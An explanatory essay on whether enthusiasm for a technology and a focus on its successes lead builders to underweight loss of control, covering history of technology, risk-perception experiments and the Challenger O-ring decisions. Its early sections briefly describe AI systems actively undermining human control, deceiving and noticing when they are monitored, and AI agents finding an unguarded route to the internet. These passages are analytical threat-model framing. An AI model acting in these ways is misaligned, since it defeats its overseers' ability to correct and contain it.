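# How enthusiasm and attention to success affect whether technology communities anticipate loss of control

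## What is being claimed about enthusiasm and loss of control?

People who build, fund and promote new technologies have a reputation for focusing on what works and giving too little weight to the chance of losing control of them. Historians and political theorists have made versions of this criticism for about half a century, and critics now make it against the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). It matters because outsiders rely on the builders for much of what they know about a new technology, including how dangerous it is, so they pick up any bias in the builders' judgement.

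A technology community consists of the researchers, engineers, managers, investors and promoters whose work or standing depends on a particular technology. Members need not like the technology, so the community includes a reactor engineer who has come to dislike reactors but not a teenager who simply loves rockets. Enthusiasm means liking a technology and expecting it to succeed. Focus on success is a habit of attending to, recording and rewarding what worked more than what failed or nearly failed. An organisation can have this habit without being enthusiastic, for instance a firm that pays bonuses for launches but keeps no record of those it called off at the last minute.

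### Origins of the idea

Eugene Ferguson was a mechanical engineer who became a historian. One of his duties at DuPont's high-explosives plants was to map where debris and body parts had landed after accidental explosions, to understand what had happened. David Hounshell describes Ferguson's later view of engineers in SHOT's *Eugene S. Ferguson*, a memorial essay for the Society for the History of Technology. Ferguson believed that engineers ultimately act out of fascination with technical challenges, which he called "technological enthusiasm", while professing that they only do society's bidding. Some of the results are harmless (his example was an electric spaghetti fork), and others place a heavy burden on society. This is a theory of why engineers choose their projects, and someone who chooses a project out of fascination can still estimate its dangers correctly.

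The historian Thomas Hughes used the phrase "technological enthusiasm" in the subtitle of *American Genesis*, his account of American invention from 1870 to 1970. *Part 2 of my review of American Genesis*, on the website Progress Forum, draws on the book to explain how that century of enthusiasm went wrong and ended, though "went wrong" is the reviewer's judgment. Hughes's treatment of Thomas Edison comes closer to the charge. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books retells it, spectacular early success fed Edison's ambition until he took on grand projects in ore separation and cement, where he failed. He failed as a businessman, though, and did not lose control of a technology. Hughes disliked the image of technology as a juggernaut. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with American Heritage, he pointed to small-town councils in Victorian England that had delayed electrification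 for years, and he thought people could tame technology quite well if they kept close track of how it interacts with society.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gave the most quotable statement of the idea at a 1954 hearing on his security clearance: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." The testimony around this line, in Polenberg's edition, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), concerns physicists who had already seen the danger. Oppenheimer was explaining why the committee he chaired had advised the US Atomic Energy Commission in October 1949 against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon, but they objected because they did not want it to exist. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote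 that its limitless destructiveness made it a danger to humanity as a whole. Oppenheimer added that he could only speculate whether the committee would have taken such a view had it had the technical ideas that came somewhat later. If the technically sweeter design changed anything, it changed the physicists' willingness to hold back rather than their awareness of the danger.

The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about the other half of the subject, technology out of control. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traced that theme through political thought and attributed the problem mainly to a failure of understanding, in which vast and complex technologies keep surprising the people who live with them, and habits of thought that once served those people well now mislead them. In *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship*, Winner (2005) turned to enthusiasm, arguing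 that American politicians, businessmen and journalists have greeted everything from canals to the internet as a boon to democracy. He argued that enthusiasts highlight hopeful instances and ignore entrenched problems. They celebrated campaign websites and small online donations while political parties used computer models, accurate down to the street intersection, to redraw electoral districts until fewer than 40 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives were competitive. This is a very good example of selective attention, but not of engineering failure, since the redistricting software did exactly what the parties wanted.

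### What it means to lose control

These writers worried about different things, including social harm, destructive weapons and the decline of citizenship. Loss of control is a narrower concern. It means that those responsible for a technology can no longer stop, correct or contain it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control in general as depending on a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which can break at any point. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the operators read temperatures and pressures, decide how to respond, and then move control rods or start pumps. A gauge may stick, the crew may misread a working gauge, or a pump may start too late. Once the fuel is overheating faster than the available water can cool it, nothing the operators do with their switches will bring the core back under control. Chin and colleagues also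 stress that control comes in degrees. A crew that has lost control of the core may still be able to keep the radioactive material inside the building.

For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of the research, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a slightly looser test, "no clear path to regaining control". It includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on the latter.

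Whether AI developers have failed to prevent loss of control depends partly on how the term is defined. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared definitions across the AI literature and in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. Some AI definitions implicitly include failures that already occur, and others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent systems. Apollo Research instead proposed a scale running from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. A critic who counts every deviation can fault developers immediately, because deviations happen, while a defender who counts only strict loss of control can clear them, because it has not occurred. The fairest course is to reserve the term for systems acting outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and to treat smaller escapes as warnings and examine how they are handled. Chin and colleagues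 prefer to define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, but this is too broad here because, by their own account, humanity has long been exposed to losing control in that sense.

### Warning in general and seeing the particular fault

General acknowledgement means saying that loss of control is possible in principle, while specific anticipation means identifying how control could be lost in a particular system and acting on it beforehand. General acknowledgement is common in AI companies. Chin and colleagues list several companies with safety policies that cover loss of control. xAI treats it as one of two major categories of AI risk and measures tendencies such as deception. Meta's policy lists capabilities that could defeat oversight, such as a model's awareness that someone is monitoring it. These policies go somewhat further than a warning because staff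 can use them to know what to look for.

A company's staff can sincerely acknowledge a danger in general and still fail to anticipate it in their own systems. For example, the company might publish a careful policy on AI agents that evade oversight while its own test network has an unguarded route to the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a serious loss of control: a system has the capability to undermine control, it has a propensity to use that capability, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Anticipating the specific danger would mean checking these conditions for one actual system, including its network connections.

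Nobody can fully anticipate loss of control, and the same report acknowledges that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every future failure mode. Builders can therefore fairly be blamed only for failing to look where the evidence already pointed. Nor can they be defended by citing general concern, because a chief executive's public alarm about AI does not prove that the company's engineers have found the open port.

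### Three versions of the claim

"Enthusiasts underestimate danger" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The most familiar claim is that enthusiasm distorts individual judgement. Liking a technology makes a person see its dangers as smaller. If this is right, people with identical information should estimate its risks differently depending on how much they like it, and their estimates should change when their feelings do. For example, someone told only about the benefits of a reactor design should lower their estimate of its hazards, although they have learned nothing about the hazards.

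In another version of the claim, success changes what an organisation counts as normal, whether or not its staff are enthusiastic. If a valve leaks slightly and nothing bad happens, staff let the next leak pass without comment and eventually treat leaking as normal for that valve. Sociologists call this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. If this version is right, an organisation should tolerate larger deviations as uneventful runs accumulate, even without new tests to justify doing so. Gloomy staff should become more tolerant along with cheerful ones, and recruits should learn the current tolerance as though it had always been the standard.

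Another possibility is that communities attract and keep confident people, without anyone's judgement shifting. Suppose five of ten engineers put the chance of a serious accident at 2% and the other five put it at 10%, for an average of 6%. If three of the more worried engineers leave, the average falls to about 4%, though nobody has changed their mind. If this explanation is right, members should differ from outsiders on the day they join, individual opinions should stay fairly steady over a career, and surveys of current members should miss those who left out of worry. A selection effect explains why a community is confident, but showing that the confidence is misplaced takes a further argument, because the people who stay might be right.

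All three could operate together, and all three are consistent with insiders worrying less than outsiders. Insiders may also worry less because they know more. A survey showing this gap is not enough to determine which of these explanations are correct.

### Too little weight, compared with what?

Underweighting a danger means giving it less weight than the evidence available at the time supported. What happened afterwards is a poor standard for judging this, even though it is the most obvious one.

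If engineers estimate a 1% chance of losing a rocket on each launch, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss in the first fifty launches is about 40%, so a loss in that period is only weak evidence against their estimate. If they had estimated one in 100,000, the chance would be about 0.05%, and a loss would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong, though not that the data they had at the time supported a higher one. A clean record is also weak evidence of low risk, since a team facing a true risk of 10% per launch would still get through five launches without a loss 59% of the time. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes such estimates even harder to judge afterward.

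In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a risk assessment which concluded that a nuclear power plant was less likely to kill the average citizen than a falling meteorite was. According to Freudenburg and Pastor's *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (1992), the commission later withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. When analysts compared the detailed estimates with operating experience, every value from experience fell outside the study's 90% confidence bands. If the bands were accurate, only about one value in ten should have done so. Comparing many values in this way is a fairer test than a single accident, because it checks the uncertainty that the study's analysts had stated. They were much too sure of their estimates, but the comparison does not show why, and people who disliked reactors might have drawn the bands just as narrowly. Freudenburg and Pastor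 note that researchers had paid relatively little attention to the "nonscientific" part of scientists' own beliefs, although many risk specialists read the 1975 study as proof that the public's fears had little to do with real danger.

One can also compare builders with people who have the same information but no stake in the result, though such people are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, and that much of this information is undisclosed. There is also no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe against which to judge developers' estimates. Some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be.

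The written record from before the event is probably the best standard available. It can show whether anyone with the same data warned of the danger, whether the organisation set a limit in advance, and whether it moved that limit after a result breached it. None of these checks requires knowing the real odds.

### What would count for and against

Records from before the outcome support the claim if they show that members of a community gave a danger less weight than equally informed people who weren't attached to the technology, and that this gap grew with how much members liked the technology or with a run of successes. Experiments give stronger support if changing people's feelings about the technology or its track record changes their estimate of the danger. Stories of accidents in which the builders were proud and the machine then failed add very little.

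The claim loses support if insiders were at least as worried as equally informed outsiders, if both groups missed the same fault, or if another cause would have been enough to explain the outcome. Companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer can judge a danger correctly and still release the product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that loss of control could result from people deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, which they could do without misjudging the risk. An engineer may also see the fault, but the warning never reaches the manager who decides. From outside, each of these cases looks like a community ignoring a danger, and telling them apart usually takes internal documents and sometimes a hearing like Oppenheimer's.

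Communities that foresaw a loss of control and prevented it leave historians little evidence, so a sample of only accidents will make builders look worse at anticipating loss of control than they are.

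## Does liking a technology make its dangers look smaller?

Psychologists can test whether enthusiasm distorts judgement by changing how people see a technology and checking whether they then rate its dangers differently. The best-known experiments of this kind concern the affect heuristic, which means judging both the risks and the benefits of something from one overall feeling ("affect") that it is good or bad. Other experiments test whether people overestimate their own control over events, which is closer to the subject of loss of control.

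### One feeling, two answers

Research on affect started from the observation that the more useful people consider a technology, the less risky they tend to consider it. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern robust across two different measures and linked it to people's overall evaluation of each technology. People who liked a technology tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

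Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed an explanation. Rating the risk of nuclear power carefully would require accident rates and radiation doses, which most people don't know. But they have images of it, perhaps of Chernobyl or a brightly lit city, and each image carries a good or bad feeling. They base their risk rating on the overall feeling, then use the same feeling to rate the benefits. Someone who likes nuclear power therefore rates its risk as low and its benefit as high without having weighed either.

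Finucane and colleagues wanted to rule out another explanation, that people might weigh the pros and cons carefully and then report the net result on whichever scale they are given. Time pressure should help to separate the two explanations, because it leaves less time for weighing, while feelings still come quickly.

Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds for each item, with a countdown on the screen and a beep when time ran out. The other 26 had no time limit.

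Students who saw more benefit in chemical plants tended to see less risk in them, but this relationship was much stronger among hurried students. The correlation was −0.62 under time pressure and −0.10 without it (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none at all). Averaged over all 23 items, the correlations were −0.37 and −0.12, respectively. For nuclear power plants they were −0.30 and −0.07, so unhurried students who thought highly of nuclear power's benefits considered it about as risky as other unhurried students did.

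This is weak evidence that years of thinking about a reactor would protect engineers from the effect. Even the unhurried students spent an average of only 127 seconds on the 23 risk ratings, or about five and a half seconds each, compared with about four and a half for the hurried group. The groups were also small, and the difference between them reached statistical significance for only five of the 23 items.

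### Hearing only one side

The other experiment in the same paper bears more directly on enthusiasm, because it changed what people knew. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 undergraduates at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and gave the ratings again. Depending on the group, all three texts described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits.

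Each text covered either the risks or the benefits of a technology, but not both. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power described independence from imported oil and an almost unlimited supply of electricity, and did not mention accidents. The text on its high risks described plants that fail in ways nobody can predict or control. The instructions said that the technologies had another side, which the texts would not cover. A person who judged risk and benefit separately would have no reason to change their rating of the one the text did not discuss.

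Many students changed their rating of a technology's risks or benefits even when the text they read discussed only the other. Those who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, but they also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. In ten of the 12 combinations of technology and text, the undiscussed rating moved in the direction that the affect heuristic predicts. Both exceptions came from texts about low benefits.

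Individual students' ratings followed the predicted pattern less consistently than the averages did. The texts shifted the rating they were meant to change in only half of 657 cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The effect is a tendency in groups, and it gives little reason to conclude that any one enthusiast's liking for a technology has influenced her estimate of its dangers.

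More than twenty years later, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people recruited online, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. It used the same technologies and texts, but statistics better suited to repeated ratings by the same person. The main result held. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between the change in the discussed rating and the change in the undiscussed one was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.75 in the original. These correlations are among group results, so they look much stronger than they would in a single person, and they are less informative than the sizes of the changes.

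| What participants read | Rating the text left alone | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |

Information about risk changed people's view of the benefits more than information about benefits changed their view of the risk. Participants who read that a technology had few benefits lowered their benefit ratings but did not see it as more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such information may provoke little emotion. Alternatively, people may know that technologies with little benefit are seldom very dangerous.

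The third row matters most for a community of enthusiasts. Hearing good things about a technology made its dangers look smaller by about six-tenths of a point. That is a modest effect from a single paragraph of text, and nobody knows whether a career spent among favourable accounts would strengthen or weaken it. If the result in the fourth row holds for builders, even those who become disillusioned with a technology's usefulness will not see more danger in it as a result.

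Efendic and colleagues also asked the American participants about their mood. The link between risk and benefit was slightly stronger in people who felt pleasant. This is weak evidence that a cheerful mood in a laboratory would strengthen the link, because few participants reported a bad mood and the researchers measured moods rather than changing them.

### Is it a mistake?

Useful technologies may really be safer. Vaccines prevent a great deal of illness and rarely hurt anyone, whereas cigarettes kill people and offer little in return. In the Australian experiment, the most extreme ratings went to cigarettes and solar power, and people can rate solar power as both beneficial and safe without using a mental shortcut. Differences between people could also reflect what they know. An engineer who knows that a new reactor has a more reliable cooling system may expect fewer accidents and also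 fewer shutdowns, and so more electricity. She would then rate the reactor's risk lower and its benefit higher than someone who didn't know about the cooling system.

Finucane and colleagues believe that actual risk and benefit tend to rise together, because society bans whatever is both dangerous and useless. If so, people who think riskier technologies tend to be less beneficial are mistaken. The claim is plausible, but the researchers argue for it rather than measure it, and cigarettes are still legal despite being dangerous and having little benefit. A negative correlation between people's ratings of risk and benefit therefore can't show on its own that anyone has made an error.

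The texts provide better evidence because people were randomly assigned which one to read. The groups started with the same knowledge on average, so facts about real reactors cannot explain why their ratings then changed differently. Reading about one side caused people to change their minds about the other.

It is harder to say whether the participants were wrong to do so. Someone who reads that nuclear power supplies a substantial share of the country's electricity might reason that the country would be unlikely to rely on plants that kept exploding. That inference has some logic. Neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendic and colleagues compared the ratings with deaths or accidents, so the participants' judgments may have become more accurate or less. Showing that people underweighted a danger requires an outside standard, such as the operating experience that analysts compared with the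 1975 reactor study.

The role of feeling is also less certain than the name "affect heuristic" suggests. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither the original experiment nor their own showed that the text changed people's ratings by changing their feelings. Their analysis found that the text changed the rating it discussed, risk or benefit, and that this in turn changed the other rating, as ordinary reasoning would also predict. Perhaps people just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Efendic and colleagues also cite newer work in which the examples people could recall affected their judgements of risk more than their feelings did. If recall drives these judgements, a community could underrate a danger because its members mostly remember successes, even if none of them is especially fond of the technology.

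I would put more weight on the practical result than on the explanation: one-sided good news lowers people's estimates of danger.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

People can think a technology is extremely dangerous and still be sure they can stop it. Psychologists use the term "illusion of control" for people's belief that they have more influence over an outcome than they do. The idea goes back to experiments that Ellen Langer published in 1975. In the most famous one, office workers could buy a lottery ticket for a dollar (Clark and Wohl, 2021). The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers chose their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matching one that a chooser had picked. When Langer later tried to buy the tickets back, the choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, according to *Illusion of Control or Passive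 Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024). The usual conclusion is that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) began their tests expecting choice to cause a robust illusion of control, but ended up arguing that it causes none. They say a selling price is a poor measure of perceived odds because people may want more money for a favourite player's card, or may dread the regret of having sold the winner. If they are right, builders may not get such an illusion from the choices they make about their technology all day.

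In most of their 17 experiments, which had 10,825 participants in total, they instead asked people how likely they were to succeed or had them bet money on it. In one lottery, participants who picked their own numbers rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and those who got random numbers rated it at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. When some numbers had better odds, people who chose their numbers bet more than those who didn't (25 cents against 20), so the method could detect a real difference.

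Choosers seemed more hopeful only when a dollar was hidden in one of a set of identical-looking boxes and people had to estimate a box's chance of holding it as a percentage. With three boxes, people who picked their own gave it a 36% chance on average, compared with 32% among people who were assigned one. Klusowski and colleagues traced this difference to a minority who already thought some boxes were luckier than others. For example, someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will pick it if allowed to choose, and will then report a better chance of winning. Choosing didn't create the belief, and choosers' highest estimate for any box was no greater than that of people who were assigned one.

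Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 participants. About 22% of the people who had chosen a box gave the three boxes unequal chances, as did 22% of those who were assigned a box and 21% of those who answered before anyone had a box. Superstitious people and people with more signs of problem gambling did so more often.

The most quoted evidence for the illusion of control is therefore weak, at least as evidence about the effect of choice. Langer also described illusions that come from familiarity, competition and active involvement, which a single guess about three boxes barely tests. Engineers are far more familiar and involved with their machines than anyone is with a football card.

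### Deciding whether and planning how

In another kind of experiment, people press a button, a light sometimes comes on, and they judge how much control they had over it. Even when the button has no effect, people report more control the more often the light comes on. In a related task described in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, people whose success rate rose during the task gave the highest ratings of control.

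In 1989, Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney used a light task to compare the state of mind of people deciding whether to pursue a goal with that of people planning how to reach a goal they have chosen. *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control* (Gollwitzer, 2003) sets out their hypothesis that people can accurately assess whether their actions control an outcome while they are deciding, but become too optimistic about their control once they are planning. To put people in the deciding state, researchers have them list the good and bad short-term and long-term consequences of a decision (Keller and Gollwitzer, 2017).

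As hypothesized, when the light came on often, the planners concluded that they had controlled it, while the people still deliberating did not. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) add that a control group, in neither state of mind, showed a significantly greater illusion of control than the deliberators but only tended to show a smaller one than the planners. Deliberation therefore seems to have protected people from an illusion that is otherwise fairly normal.

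Taylor and Gollwitzer's experiments in *Effects of mindset on positive illusions* also compared how vulnerable people felt to risk. People who were deliberating felt more at risk than people who were planning, and they were also in a worse mood and thought less well of themselves. The participants were judging risks to themselves, which is quite different from judging whether a reactor will overheat.

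None of this requires enthusiasm, since a reluctant engineer with an approved design and a deadline is planning just as a keen one is. Oppenheimer's committee, by contrast, was still deliberating when it considered the hydrogen bomb. Keller and Gollwitzer note that planners also tend to ignore peripheral information and to give the advantages of a course of action more weight than its drawbacks, and that this state of mind carries over into unrelated tasks. In a control room, the peripheral information might be an odd gauge reading unrelated to the day's test. However, Gollwitzer wrote or co-wrote all of these accounts, and they report no replications of the light task comparable to the large ones that overturned the lottery result.

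These experiments also have a built-in bias. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, reports an objection by Francesca Gino and colleagues that people who have no control can only overestimate it. If the button does nothing, every mistaken answer counts as an illusion of control, including a careless one. Builders usually have a lot of control, so they can err in either direction. An operator who can stop a reactor in 99 emergencies out of 100, but believes the figure is 90, underestimates her control. Collins thinks underestimating control could be the more serious error in everyday life. With a dangerous technology, though, it might lead someone to shut down a plant needlessly, which is expensive but seldom irreversible.

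### From students to professionals

Participants in the affect experiments were students with average ages of 19 and 21, or volunteers recruited online. As far as anyone knows, none had designed a reactor or had a salary that depended on the answer. They spent seconds or minutes judging hazards that had been in the news for decades. Feelings might influence judgments more when a technology is new and has no long public record to consult, but they might influence specialists less, because specialists know things about the design. Surveys of technical experts cover people more like those in technology communities, but they lack the random assignment that makes the experiments useful.

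The participants also gave a single rating for overall risk. Someone whose rating drops by half a point after reading about cheap electricity might still insist on a second shutdown system. Keeping a technology under control depends on this kind of specific anticipation, which the ratings did not measure.

In *Trading on Illusions* (2003), Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues studied 107 professional traders at four investment banks in the City of London. The traders played a computer game in which they tried to raise a moving line on a chart by pressing keys. The instructions said the keys might have some effect, but they had none. Traders who thought they had more success in moving the line got worse ratings from their managers for analysis, risk management and contribution to profits. They also earned less.

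This is better evidence than students' behavior with lottery tickets, because it connects the illusion to performance in a job with real money at stake. It is still only a correlation, and weaker traders may have had other faults that also affected their results in the game. The study compared traders with one another, so it does not show that they are more prone to the illusion than people in other jobs. Traders learn quickly whether they made money, yet some still felt strongly that they controlled a line they could not move. Engineers guarding against an accident that happens once in a thousand years don't get that daily feedback.

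## Why does a run of successes make failure seem less likely?

Engineers guarding against a rare accident usually go long periods without seeing one. Each uneventful day is some evidence that the machine is safe, but it is hard to judge how much. NASA, the American space agency, misjudged this evidence twice with the space shuttle. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard. The fault that destroyed each shuttle had already appeared on earlier flights that ended safely.

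### The burnt O-rings

The shuttle took off using two solid-fuel boosters, each a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later worked out how both came to accept that hot gas was reaching them.

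Some NASA engineers distrusted the joint before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the two sides of the joint apart, although Thiokol had calculated that it would push them together. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". A few months later he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". Thiokol's engineers did not believe the movement would cause serious trouble. The boosters got larger rings and thicker shims, but kept the same basic joint.

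On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres) into an O-ring in a booster joint. Nobody raised this at the review that cleared the third flight. At the end of 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center formally stopped relying on the joint's second O-ring, because the joint might open too far for that ring to seal. Managers at Marshall and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, still assumed that the second ring would usually work.

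The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with two more damaged rings. Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. NASA accepted that some erosion would happen and kept flying with a margin of about 5%.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch so far. Gas got past the first ring in one joint and heated the second. Thiokol concluded that low temperatures made such leaks more likely, and judged the condition undesirable but "acceptable". By the final review for the next flight, its 18-page analysis had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

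On a flight that April, a ring in one booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. Only the backup ring held, and it had started to burn too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

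Mulloy's reason was that his team had decided the faulty ring slipped through a leak test because the putty alone could hold the test pressure, so they raised the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told him that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, he should have suspected it for the other joints too. The written record supports the charge that NASA gave too little weight to signs of failure, because NASA had set a limit in advance, a flight had broken it, and NASA had flown again with the same joint. Ordinary error also played a part. Five days before Challenger's last launch, staff marked the problem as closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy called a mistake.

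### How damage became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. Vaughan (2015) argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, that NASA insiders repeatedly saw evidence that something was wrong and redefined it as acceptable, without hiding it or gambling with it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes much of this to the order in which the evidence reached them.

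Some warning signs about the shuttle's boosters were mixed: a damaged flight would be followed by one with little or no damage, so engineers concluded that their latest fix had worked. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Other signs looked weak, such as the January 1985 damage, which came after record cold in Florida that nobody expected to recur. By 1985, nozzle joints showed erosion or leaks on most flights, and damage had become so common that it looked like proof that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

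As successes accumulated, some worried staff grew tolerant along with cheerful ones, but others did not. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure while working on a fix. The nozzle damage changed his mind. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, the result would be "loss of human life", and he asked for a full-time team. Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem. He told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people". Ray seems never to have accepted the joint.

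People in this technology community had anticipated the specific fault in writing six months before it caused any deaths. Thiokol set up a task force that August, but two of its members soon complained of delays and a lack of support, and the shuttle kept flying with the same joint. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers opposed it, and the company at first advised against flying below 53°F, but its management reversed that advice. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the people who decided to launch did not know about the original advice or the O-rings' recent history.

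Past success was only one reason the shuttle kept flying. Vaughan gives as much weight to two others. One was pressure to keep to the launch schedule, on which NASA's annual funding partly depended. The other was what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that senior managers relied on the project teams' own analysis and had no separate way to check it. Either could have kept the shuttle flying even if nobody had been reassured by earlier landings.

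### What 24 safe flights can show

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

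The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before January 1986. If the risk on each flight is *p*, and flights are independent, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest risk that the record does not rule out at that level:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

If the shuttle had killed its crew on an average of one flight in nine, NASA would still have had a better than 5% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without losing a crew. The highest failure rate that meets this 5% threshold falls slowly as safe flights accumulate.

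| Safe flights in a row | Highest risk per flight not ruled out | Chance of this record if the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 79% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 298 | 1.0% | 5% |

Ruling out the engineers' figure would therefore have taken about 298 safe flights, or 33 years at NASA's 1985 rate of nine flights a year. Confirming the managers' figure the same way, by ruling out anything higher, would have taken about 300,000 flights.

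The record also did little to show which estimate was right. Twenty-four safe flights were almost certain under the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 and 79% likely under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after the 24th. A single failure is far more informative, because it is a thousand times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000.

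NASA had better evidence than the shuttle's own short record. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the count had carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

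Engineers also disagreed among themselves, so their contrast with managers was not perfectly neat. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300 and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. The managers misjudged the risk only if they believed their own number, and Feynman did not know whether they did. He suggested that they might have been reassuring the government to protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

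### When each flight is a different test

This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same from flight to flight, but the shuttle's risk varied because NASA kept changing the boosters and the conditions they flew in.

In the leak test, for example, technicians pumped gas between the two O-rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the gas by itself and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes focused jets of hot gas onto the rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure increased. NASA also switched to another putty in 1983 because the supplier had stopped making the original,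 so a safe flight in 1982 had tested a different putty with fewer holes in it.

The rings in the joints between Challenger's booster segments were at 31°F (−1°C) at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The night before, managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which rings had been damaged and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. They left out the flights without damage. Across all 24 flights, rings were damaged on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference to which seven flights had damage, the chance that those seven would include the four coldest was about 1 in 300.

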